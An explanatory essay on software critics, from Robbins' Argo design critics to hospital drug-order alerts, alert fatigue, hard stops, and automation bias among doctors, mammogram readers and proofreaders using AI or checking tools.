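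Robbins describes an architect who is designing a web page editor and has chosen a spelling component called SpellQuick. An Argo critic searches the library for possible replacements, which must be able to handle messages with the same names and the same number and types of arguments. It finds FlexiSpell and FreeSpell, and adds an item to the list suggesting that the architect evaluate them.

The critic has not established that either component is better, or even that the matching messages mean the same thing. Robbins calls this approach "pessimistic" because a critic reports possible problems without having to prove they exist. The architect can switch to FlexiSpell, or dismiss the comment and type a reason. If he doesn't want to think about components yet, he can press "Hush" to hide the item for several minutes or tell Argo to withdraw all comments of that type.

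The designer can also ignore Argo's to-do list, which Robbins includes as a possible outcome. The list may then bring back the problem with passive FRAMER, because a designer who doesn't open it until the end learns about an early mistake just as late. But Argo will already have the comment waiting, because it looks for mistakes even when the designer doesn't suspect any.

Robbins assessed how well 13 critiquing systems supported five stages of critiquing. A system has to select the rules that apply, detect a problem and advise the designer. It can then help her improve the design and record what she decided. Most of the systems did little for the last two stages. They were also small research projects with little practical use, and Robbins concluded in 1998 that nobody had yet deployed an "industrial strength" critiquing system. He partly blamed the lack of shared software, since each team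 had started almost from scratch.

Robbins took spelling checkers, which had moved from separate programs into the word processor, as a model. He thought the code checker "lint" could become a critic in the same way if someone built it into a text editor and organised its warnings better. Programmers' editors now commonly underline a suspicious line as the programmer types it and offer to repair it. This does much of what Robbins wanted, though few users would call it a critiquing system.

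### Designers who know better

Robbins reports that Sumner, Bonnardel and Kallak observed four professionals using VDDE, a program for designing telephone menus such as those in voicemail. Its critics checked for incomplete menus and departures from style guidelines, such as one that callers should always be able to leave a menu by pressing the star key. When a critic flagged a problem, the experienced designers tended to keep their designs unchanged and explain why their decisions were correct.

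This could mean that the comments were useless to experts, or that the experts were stubborn. Robbins suggests using their replies to record the reasons for their design choices. Designers rarely write these down, and a critic they disagree with gives them a reason to do so. A colleague who takes over the menu a year later can then find out that the missing star key was deliberate. Silverman and Mezher proposed that a program should also learn from such rejections and stop repeating the criticism. That would spare the designer the repetition, but she may have rejected the comment for a reason peculiar to one menu and still need it for the next.

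The VDDE designers also learned to anticipate the critics and changed what they did to avoid triggering them. This is just learning if the rule is sound, but Robbins warns that designers who misunderstand a rule may develop "superstitious" habits, avoiding choices the program would not have objected to.

Habits like these could make designs more alike. Generic critics add to this effect, since they represent what most people in the field already do. ICADS, a critic for apartment plans, had a rule that the master bedroom should be away from the main entrance because people prefer it private and quiet. In a building with a courtyard at the front and a railway behind, the rule would put the bedroom on the noisy side. An architect who knows the site can overrule it, but a less confident one may not. A firm that counts unresolved comments could end up designing the same apartment for every site.

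Fischer's group had a partial answer in its collection of arguments, which could include opposing views, and in perspectives, which let designers work to different standards. The group's kitchen critics were also analytical, so they contained no preferred layout to steer people towards. But somebody has to write an unconventional perspective before anyone can switch to it, and a designer with an original idea about kitchens is unlikely to find it already in the program. Four designers of telephone menus are too few to establish whether critics make designs converge.

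### Keeping the rules up to date

Rules also go out of date. Fischer and colleagues point out that the principles of interface design changed when windows and icons replaced screens of plain text. Their remedy was JANUS-MODIFIER, a version of JANUS that let designers edit the program's knowledge, including its rules. Each rule was a separate unit, so designers could change one without breaking the others.

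The rules could still contradict each other. A new rule that keeps the refrigerator near the door, for easy unloading of shopping, may conflict with an old one that keeps it near the stove. A designer may also delete a rule simply because it annoys her. This matters much more for a rule from the fire code than for one about the position of a dishwasher, so a firm would probably want to let its designers edit only some of the rules.

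Robbins thought rules should have a life cycle that includes retirement, and Argo let designers email the people who maintained its critics to say whether a comment was useful. This is less ambitious than having designers rewrite the rules themselves, but may be more realistic. According to Robbins, many researchers had worked on ways for users to program for themselves, but none had shown that practising designers found them useful.

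Other rules are hard to apply even when they are up to date. KRI/AG, a critic with about 70 rules for user interfaces, advised designers to provide keyboard shortcuts for the most frequently used menu items. The program could detect that a menu had no shortcuts, but the drawing didn't show which items people would use most.

### What language and vision models change

A language model can read both code and a written request for what it should do, so it can comment on whether the code solves the problem, which LISP-CRITIC could not do. A model that accepts images can comment on a sketch of a kitchen without making the designer rebuild it from a palette of standard units. Bob could mention that the Smiths are selling in two years, and the model could take this into account even if no questionnaire covered it.

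A model that looks at a picture of a menu has no more information than KRI/AG about which commands people will use most. It can make a good guess, since "Save" is popular in most programs, but the guess will be least reliable for unusual software, whose designers most need the help.

The reply that designers can edit the rules is also harder to defend when the critic is a language model. When HYDRA gives bad advice, a designer can find the rule behind it, read the argument for that rule and change either one. A language model's comment does not come from a separate rule that she can open. She can instruct the model to stop recommending double-bowl sinks, but she then has to check whether the instruction has affected its other comments.

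The older studies suggest that counting how many comments designers act on would be a misleading way to evaluate such a critic. FRAMER's users followed advice they did not understand, and VDDE's experienced designers rejected comments for reasons that may have been good or bad. In code, researchers can plant known faults and measure how many of them programmers find with and without the critic, and how long programmers spend on false alarms.

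Kitchen plans have no equivalent of a planted bug, apart from building code violations. Researchers could instead show clients unlabeled plans from before and after the critique and ask which kitchen they would rather live with. They could also give the same brief to two groups of designers, one with the critic and one without, and measure how much the plans vary within each group. Clients' preferences alone would not reveal whether the critic, even if it improved kitchens on average, led designers to produce nearly identical ones.

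## Drug-order alerts: when a machine should interrupt

Hospitals use critics far more widely than kitchen designers did, though they rarely use that name. A doctor who orders a drug on a hospital computer is proposing a plan. The software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of drug facts, and displays an alert if it finds a problem such as an allergy or a harmful interaction with another drug. Most of these programs are active, analytical critics.

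*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a 2022 study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 4.4 million alerts on 5.1 million drug orders. Inpatient orders set off more than three alerts each, on average. Staff overrode 95% of the alerts, which means they went ahead anyway. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, published in 2026, reports a higher override rate, 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in a single year.

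### Threshold, moment and force

Whoever sets up the software has to choose how likely or serious a problem must be before an alert appears. A lower threshold catches more bad orders but also flags more sound ones.

The designer also chooses when an alert appears. Interaction alerts usually appear when someone selects a drug, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. The order is easy to change at that point, but the alert may interrupt a doctor who was already about to lower the dose or stop the other drug. Waiting until she signs the order avoids this but leaves her more to undo, much as FRAMER's users had more to undo when they asked for comments too late. A pharmacist can also review the signed order, as long as the patient hasn't yet had the drug.

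Hospital alerts sometimes interrupt at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that reminded doctors to check which drugs a new patient took at home. Pharmacists do part of that job, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacists had finished.

The last choice is how forceful the alert should be. A passive alert appears on the screen and needs no response. An interruptive alert makes the doctor respond before she can continue, sometimes by giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order altogether.

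At an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, prescription-review software issues three types of alert. Doctors can ignore a reminder, must revise the prescription or give a written reason after a warning, and must revise it after a mandatory alert. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024, in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. Reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings 54% and mandatory alerts 97%.

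The hospital did not assign these levels at random, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of problem at each level. For instance, alerts about dose or frequency stopped 68% of prescriptions, while alerts that a drug did not match the diagnosis stopped only 2%. A stopped prescription also counts as a success in these figures whether or not the rule behind the alert was right for that patient.

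### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose doctors enter 1,000 orders, of which 20 would harm the patient. A critic catches 90% of the harmful orders and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It raises 18 true alerts and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of its alerts are right.

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of orders that are harmful, s is the proportion of harmful orders the critic catches, and f is the proportion of sound orders it wrongly flags. Because sound orders are so much more common, f matters far more than s:

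| Critic | True alerts | False alerts | Share right | Harmful orders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 2 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 20 | 98 | 17% | 0 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 18 | about 20 | 48% | 2 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 2% | 14 | about 20 | 42% | 6 |

A warning helps only if someone acts on it, so the last critic could be more useful than the first even though it misses six harmful orders instead of two. If doctors dismiss 80% of the first critic's alerts without telling the true ones from the false, they act on fewer than four of its 18 true alerts. The last critic, which gives fewer alerts, would do better if doctors acted on just over a quarter of its 14 true ones, but this arithmetic doesn't show whether they would.

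Real programs can do worse than the invented one. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, software raised alerts on 10.5% of 374,133 orders. Reviewers checked 382 of the alerts and judged 7.3% of those clinically relevant. The relevant share of all alerts was probably higher, because the reviewers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

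The share also depends on what counts as a correct alert. Two drugs may interact in principle without the interaction mattering to a particular patient, and an interaction that matters may still do no harm. For *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues had pharmacists search more than 2,000 patient charts from five Australian hospitals. They identified 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) harmed the patient.

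One in 186 potential interactions is harmful. If dismissing an alert takes ten seconds, a program that flagged every potential interaction would use about half an hour of staff time for each harmful one. A hospital might gladly spend that time to prevent an injury. The larger problem is that staff who dismiss the other 185 alerts learn to dismiss the one that matters.

### Alert fatigue and what overrides measure

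*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can create a habit of overriding alerts, so that clinicians also miss true ones. This is usually called alert fatigue. There is some evidence that the number of alerts matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But the study relied partly on self-reports, and wards with more alerts may also have sicker patients and less time.

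Researchers have measured alert fatigue loosely. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which was based on the number of alerts. They recommend looking for a large, lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. Most hospitals report the override rate instead.

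O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the available studies and put the override rate for interaction alerts at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A high override rate may just mean that the alerts are poor. A perfect doctor using the first critic in the table would override 84% of its alerts, because 98 of the 116 are false.

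To find out whether doctors are right to override, researchers have experts review the patients' charts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry (2020)* gathered 23 studies, in which the experts judged anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. One of them, by Nanji and colleagues, covered American outpatients between 2009 and 2011 and separated the alerts by type:

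| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they wrongly overrode about 6% of all allergy alerts and 69% of all kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference.

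The table also gives reason to doubt that fatigue explains all the overrides. Ray and colleagues argue that worn-out clinicians would override every type of alert at a similar rate. These doctors overrode 29% of one type and 85% of another, so they were at least noticing the type of alert. They may have underestimated the danger to the kidneys, and a clearer explanation might help them more than fewer alerts would.

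"Appropriate" is an unreliable standard, though. In two intensive-care studies in the 2020 review, experts judged overrides of interaction alerts, approving 82% in one study and none in the other. Experts within a study usually agreed closely, probably because they had first settled on shared criteria, but those criteria differed between teams.

An override can also mean that the alert worked. One of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding is that they "will monitor" the patient. A doctor warned that two drugs together may affect the heart might keep both and order a heart tracing. She has acted on the warning, but the software records an override. Another doctor may choose the same reason because it is the quickest way past the alert, and then do nothing. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the recorded reasons revealed little about alert fatigue.

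### The warfarin trial

If doctors dismiss too many important warnings, an obvious remedy is to make them harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in 2006 and 2007 and published the results in 2010.

They picked a combination known to be dangerous, so the alert wasn't one of the trivial warnings that give alerts a bad reputation. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, quotes Strom as calling this one of "the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

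The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one group, ordering both drugs triggered a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. In the other, a pharmacist intervened, as was already the practice at the hospitals.

The desired response was for the clinician not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the group with the stop and 13.5% of 148 alerts in the comparison group. The university's review board had initially rejected the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that it would be unethical to withhold it from patients in the comparison group.

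After six months the board halted the trial because four patients in the group with the stop had not received a drug they needed on time, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, note that some were cases of "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation". None of the four patients came to harm.

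Four delays in 194 alerts is about one in 49. Judging by the comparison group's rate, the stop prevented around 85 orders, or about 21 for each delay. Whether that benefit justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled. The main measure counted orders, so it doesn't show whether a doctor switched to a safer antibiotic, gave up, or meant to come back later. It may also understate the pharmacists' effect, since any doctor they persuaded after the first ten minutes would have counted as a failure.

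With only four cases, the true rate of delays could be much higher or lower. The delays happened because some patients need both drugs. Penn Medicine puts the number who receive both at about 300 a year, including some with HIV. The software could not recognise these patients, and when it blocked an order, the patient went without the drug until somebody noticed.

### Fewer, better-aimed alerts

Another remedy is to interrupt less often and with more accurate alerts. Hospitals have tried removing minor warnings, using more of the patient's record and replacing hand-written rules with statistical models.

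MedGuard uses machine learning to judge whether a prescription fits the patient's recorded diagnoses. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a study published in 2025, it raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of those alerts. Doctors usually override a larger share of alerts. MedAware, a similar program tested on a hospital ward, raised alerts on only 0.4% of prescriptions, and 43% of those alerts were accepted.

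Accepting an alert doesn't necessarily make the patient safer, however. A doctor could accept a MedGuard alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which completes the record but leaves the patient on the same drug. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the alerts.

Alerts based on narrow rules can win doctors' acceptance without machine learning. One alert warned about anti-inflammatory painkillers only for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 96% of alerts for patients who had not taken such a drug before, but only 40% for patients who had.

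So the doctors were reasonably using a fact about the patient that the rule ignored. Someone who has already taken a drug safely is less likely to react badly to it, although a week's treatment doesn't prove that a year's would be safe. Software can also consider past tolerance. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, describes HELIOT, a prototype that combines notes on past reactions with drugs the patient has since tolerated. It outperformed ordinary allergy rules in a test on synthetic patients, not real ones.

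The best trial of filtering alerts with real patients took place in nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker and colleagues restricted interaction alerts to drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care, and the units switched to the new alerts in random order. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations with the new alerts, after adjustment for differences between units and patients. Bell and colleagues also list a shorter stay in intensive care as a benefit.

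Even this trial doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer alerts. Only five of the units had interaction alerts beforehand, so the other four went from none to a short, relevant list. The result supports well-chosen alerts over a baseline in which some units had poorly chosen alerts and others had none.

There is much less evidence that alerts reduce harm. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight controlled studies good enough to include, with a total of 43,413 patients. Alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce deaths or the harmful interactions they targeted.

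Bell and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from 69 studies of many kinds of alert. Prescribing improved in 84% of the studies, and patients did better in seven of the 11 that measured outcomes. But most of the studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria, and randomised trials, the better design, found improved prescribing less often than the other studies did (about 62% against 89%). The two reviews are compatible if alerts often change what doctors order but the changes seldom matter much to patients.

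Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, studied opioid alerts in five Australian hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the alerts, the odds that a patient had any potential drug interaction fell by almost half, but the odds of a clinically relevant one did not change significantly. Perhaps doctors stopped prescribing the combinations that were easy to avoid and kept the ones they thought the patient needed. Only 11 of the 1,144 patients were harmed, too few to tell whether the alerts prevented harm.

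Accurate targeting doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Several common drugs can set off a dangerous heart rhythm by lengthening the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover. For ten of these drugs, an American health system added an interruptive alert that appeared if an earlier heart tracing had shown a very long interval. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool (2025)* covered 178,097 hospital stays. The alert picked out the right patients, whose odds of a dangerously long interval were more than twice as high as other patients'. Doctors complied on screen 60% of the time, but the overall risk was no lower than before the alerts.

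Deaths were higher afterwards, but this is weak evidence against the alert because the data run from 2011 to 2024 and the later years include the Covid-19 pandemic. The failure to reduce the risk is more informative. Knowing that a patient is in danger helps only if the doctor has a better option. For example, if every alternative for severe nausea also affects the heart, an alert about the first choice may just lead the doctor to prescribe the second.

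### When the software can refuse

Perry Miller wanted the anaesthetist to choose the final plan, with ATTENDING pointing out its risks. A passive alert also leaves the choice to the doctor, as does an interruption that she can dismiss with a reason. With a hard stop, she still proposes the order, but the software determines whether the patient gets it, and she remains responsible for a patient she can't treat as she thinks best.

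A critiquing system with partial knowledge can be useful when it advises prescribers, but dangerous when it can block their orders. Blocking an order is a decision about the patient's care, just as choosing a treatment is, and it can leave a patient with a serious infection without an antibiotic. To block safely, the program would have to recognise which patients need a dangerous drug combination, and that takes the kind of knowledge that critiquing systems were supposed to be able to do without.

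Some orders deserve a hard stop. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is almost always fatal if someone injects it into the fluid around the spine. No patient needs it there, so the software can't block a justified order, and the doctor can immediately order the drug into a vein instead. Combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is also dangerous, but it can sometimes be justified. For combinations like that, an alert that names a safer antibiotic and lets the doctor continue seems better, with a pharmacist following up.

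Unlike the nearly hard stop, a pharmacist can listen to the doctor's reasons. The Shanghai hospital had pharmacists review doctors' responses to some of its warnings. If a pharmacist was online, a doctor who gave a reason for keeping a prescription had to wait up to 30 seconds for the pharmacist's decision. If no decision came in that time, the prescription went through. Pharmacists disapproved 220 prescriptions. Doctors rejected 60 of those decisions, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions went ahead. Doctors therefore kept the final say at this warning level, after a pharmacist had challenged them.

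The people who write the rules gain influence as well. In April 2024 the Shanghai pharmacists revised the permitted dose of one nasal spray for children aged three to 11. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the spray's dose, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, 85% of the prescriptions flagged for the spray's dose did not go out as written. The new limit may well have been right, but a few pharmacists changed the treatment of thousands of children by editing one rule, and each doctor saw only the alerts on her own prescriptions.

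## Prescribing, mammography and spelling: what people miss when the critic is silent

When a doctor orders a drug and sees no alert, the screen doesn't show why. The order may be sound, or the software may have no rule for the problem or lack the blood test result that its rule needs. The hospital may also have switched the alert off because doctors kept overriding it.

Doctors still have some reason to feel reassured when no alert appears. In the earlier example, the critic catches 18 of the 20 harmful orders in every 1,000. It raises no alert on 884 orders, and only two of those are harmful. So an order has a 1 in 50 chance of being harmful before the check, and a 1 in 442 chance if no alert appears.

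But that figure is an average over all kinds of fault. If the software checks for allergies but not kidney function, the lack of an alert is good evidence only about allergies. A doctor can make that distinction only if she knows what the software checks. If she takes the lack of an alert as approval of the whole order, she may make an omission error under reliance, missing a fault that she would have found without the software. Researchers measure these errors by comparing how often people miss the same faults with a silent critic and with no critic.

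### Medical students and missing alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient had a short history and a list of drugs to enter, one of which was too dangerous to prescribe. For three patients, the software flagged the dangerous drug. For another three, it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead. For the remaining three, the students knew no software was checking their work.

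Without the software, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases. They missed it in 8.3% of cases when the software flagged it, and in 77.8% when it failed to. The researchers assigned patients to the three conditions at random, so harder cases don't explain the difference.

The researchers had also warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the drug reference built into the system. They did not say which kinds of error the software looked for.

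The false alerts complicate the result. A student who had just dealt with an alert about a safe drug may have thought she had found the problem with that patient and stopped looking. Some of the extra misses could come from this distraction rather than from the missing alert. The experiment had no condition in which the software raised no alerts at all. The students were also inexperienced, and no real patient was at risk. Still, the effect was large, and it appeared with lists of both three and eight drugs, and whether or not the researchers interrupted the students.

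### Cancers the software left unmarked

In the early 2000s, some breast-screening centres tried software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A British trial of one program, R2 ImageChecker, found that on average it did not change how well readers decided which women to recall for more tests. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to study how readers judged them.

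*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used 60 cases with many more of these failures. Thirty of the women had cancer. The software had marked the right place in only ten of them, only other places in 11, and nothing in nine. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and the result was so poor that the researchers then showed the same cases, without any marks, to 19 other readers.

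| Type of case | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers who used the software recalled 33% of the women with unmarked cancers, while readers without it recalled 54%.

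The program usually put about two marks on each case, so a case with none stood out. Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways this could have misled readers. They may have searched an unmarked film less thoroughly, or they may have seen something doubtful and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. The second would mean using the program to judge what they had found, although it was designed only to help them find things.

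The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with the software also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so they may have been less willing to recall anyone. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the groups was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only nine for correctly marked ones.

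Many readers did not notice how badly the software was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five said its marks were more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

### Proofreading a business letter

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, ran a similar test with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker. The Daily Northwestern's *Pitt study fails MS Word grammar spell checker* (2003) reported early figures from 33 undergraduates who corrected a business letter. Students with higher verbal test scores averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it. Those with lower scores averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it.

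These totals combine errors that the students overlooked with errors that they introduced by following bad advice. The finished study, with 65 students, separated the two. Its letter contained five errors that Word's checker flagged, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it wrongly flagged. The checker helped both stronger and weaker students with the errors it flagged. On the errors it missed, the stronger students did much better than the weaker ones when the checker was off. Turning it on about doubled the number of these errors that the stronger students left uncorrected, and they lost their advantage.

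Galletta had expected the software to mislead mainly the weaker writers. The result makes sense if people who rely on a checker stop using their own skill, because the stronger students had more of it to lose. But the groups were small, and the software is now more than 20 years old.

### Readers with current AI

Mammography software has improved greatly since 2004, but readers still miss more of the cancers it misses when they use it than when they read alone. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without help and, six weeks later, again with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it.

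An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked. On those 14 cases, they fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Perhaps readers also looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected in 2004.

All ten readers used the AI in the second round, so a general change between the rounds could look like an effect of the software. The readers became better at clearing healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, which again suggests that they were recalling fewer people overall. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had little experience with AI and that the study covered only one company's product. Missed cancers made up nearly a quarter of the cases, a far higher share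 than any reader would see at work.

The same software can draw attention to one place at the expense of another. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a 2025 study of 12 radiologists, who detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They also spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the cancer is in a flagged area, but otherwise a narrow focus can lead people to miss even large objects. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* cites an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for small nodules in lung scans. Researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it.

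Other studies are more encouraging. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counted 86 disagreements between an AI system and a majority of the radiologists using it. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, mostly because the AI had missed a fracture. So experts can find fractures that the AI doesn't flag, but this count leaves out every fracture that both the AI and most of the radiologists missed.

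*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied readers who gave a second opinion on mammograms. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from an AI rather than a colleague. People may relax at least as much when another person has checked the work as when a machine has.

Language models find it harder to notice that something is missing than that something is wrong. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to correct lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions, some with two wrong entries and others missing two right ones. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, caught 71% of the wrong entries but only 10% of the missing ones. A version ten times larger caught 86% of the wrong entries and 38% of the missing ones, but it proposed more than five needless additions to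 each list that was already complete. These models are well behind the best available in 2026, but a leading model tested in the same work had the same weakness to a different degree.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar problem when models checked clinical notes written by AI. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, did not make the models good enough at spotting omissions to be useful. People do not seem to miss omissions more often than false statements. In a study the paper cites, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors of either kind.

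If a language model has no comment on a treatment plan, the doctor has better evidence that each step is sound than that no step is missing. If she has time to check the plan herself, she should spend it looking for what the plan leaves out.

### How far these tools resemble critics

Mammography software, unlike a critic, marks the film whether or not the reader has formed an opinion. Alberdi's readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, but they didn't have to record a decision first.

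Although prescribing software and spelling checkers respond to what a person enters, the students in these experiments used them to check prescriptions and a letter that other people had written. This is realistic, since junior doctors often enter drugs that a patient was already taking, but it leaves out the person's own reasoning, which much of the argument for critics depends on.

The experiments therefore provide strong evidence about people who review work alongside a critic, and weaker evidence about people who propose a plan and then submit it to one. The AIDA studies are closer to the second case, but they were too short to show whether people come to depend on the critic to catch their mistakes. AIDA's designers identified this risk and said it was unexplored.

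### When a critic helps on balance

A critic that makes people less careful can still leave them better off, because it also catches faults. Let m0 be the share of faults a person misses when working alone, and m1 the share she misses when she relies on a critic and it raises no alert. Let s be the share of faults that the critic catches. If she corrects everything the critic flags, the two together miss

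m1 × (1 − s)

This is lower than m0 when s is greater than 1 − m0/m1. With Lyell's figures of 49.1% for m0 and 77.8% for m1, the critic has to catch more than about 37% of faults to be worth having. The table applies the same figures to 1,000 faulty prescriptions, of which a person working alone would miss 491.

| Share the critic catches | Faults missed with the critic | Extra misses among unflagged faults |
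|---|---|---|
| 30% | 545 | 201 |
| 50% | 389 | 144 |
| 80% | 156 | 57 |
| 95% | 39 | 14 |

With a critic that catches 80% of faults, the total number missed falls by 335. But the person misses 156 of the 200 faults the critic doesn't flag, and she would have missed only 98 of them working alone. Whenever m1 is higher than m0, people do worse on the faults the critic doesn't flag, however good it is overall. The patients who are harmed are also not the ones who benefit. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, argue that anyone introducing such a tool has to weigh the benefit to some patients against the damage to others.

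The model treats m1 as fixed, but it probably rises as the critic improves, since people rely more on software that is seldom wrong. Even if the person stops checking altogether, so that m1 is 100%, the person and the critic together miss only what the critic misses. On Lyell's figures, any critic that catches more than 51% of faults would still reduce the total missed.

A more serious problem is that people do not correct everything a critic flags. Lyell's students still prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of cases with a correct alert, which raises the break-even point from 37% to about 41%. It may be considerably higher for hospital doctors, who override most of their alerts.

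### When people and critics miss the same things

The formula also assumes that the critic is no more likely to catch the faults a person would have found anyway, which is false in mammography. Alberdi's second group of readers, who never saw the software's marks, recalled 90% of the women whose cancers it had marked correctly but only 46% of those whose cancers it had left unmarked. A faint cancer in dense tissue is hard for both the software and a person to see.

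An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 faults are obvious and 500 are subtle. A person working alone misses 50 of the obvious faults and 440 of the subtle ones, 490 in all. When she relies on a critic and gets no alert, she misses 60% of the obvious faults and 96% of the subtle ones, an average of 78%. If the critic catches half of each kind, she and the critic together miss 390 faults, as the formula predicts. If it catches all the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones, they miss 480, almost as many as she would miss alone, even though the critic still catches half of all faults. If it catches all the subtle faults and none of the obvious ones, they miss 300, the fewest of the three cases.

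To use the formula properly, researchers have to measure m1 on the faults that the critic actually misses. Lyell and colleagues chose which alerts to withhold, so their 77.8% may not apply to the faults that a commercial product misses.

Current AI seems to miss some of the same cancers that people miss. *AI to Reduce the Interval Cancer Rate of Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2025) tested an AI system on 334 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and it located 84% of them. It also located 73 of 224 cancers (33%) that were found only after radiologists had judged the scans clear, according to Patient Safety Learning (2025).

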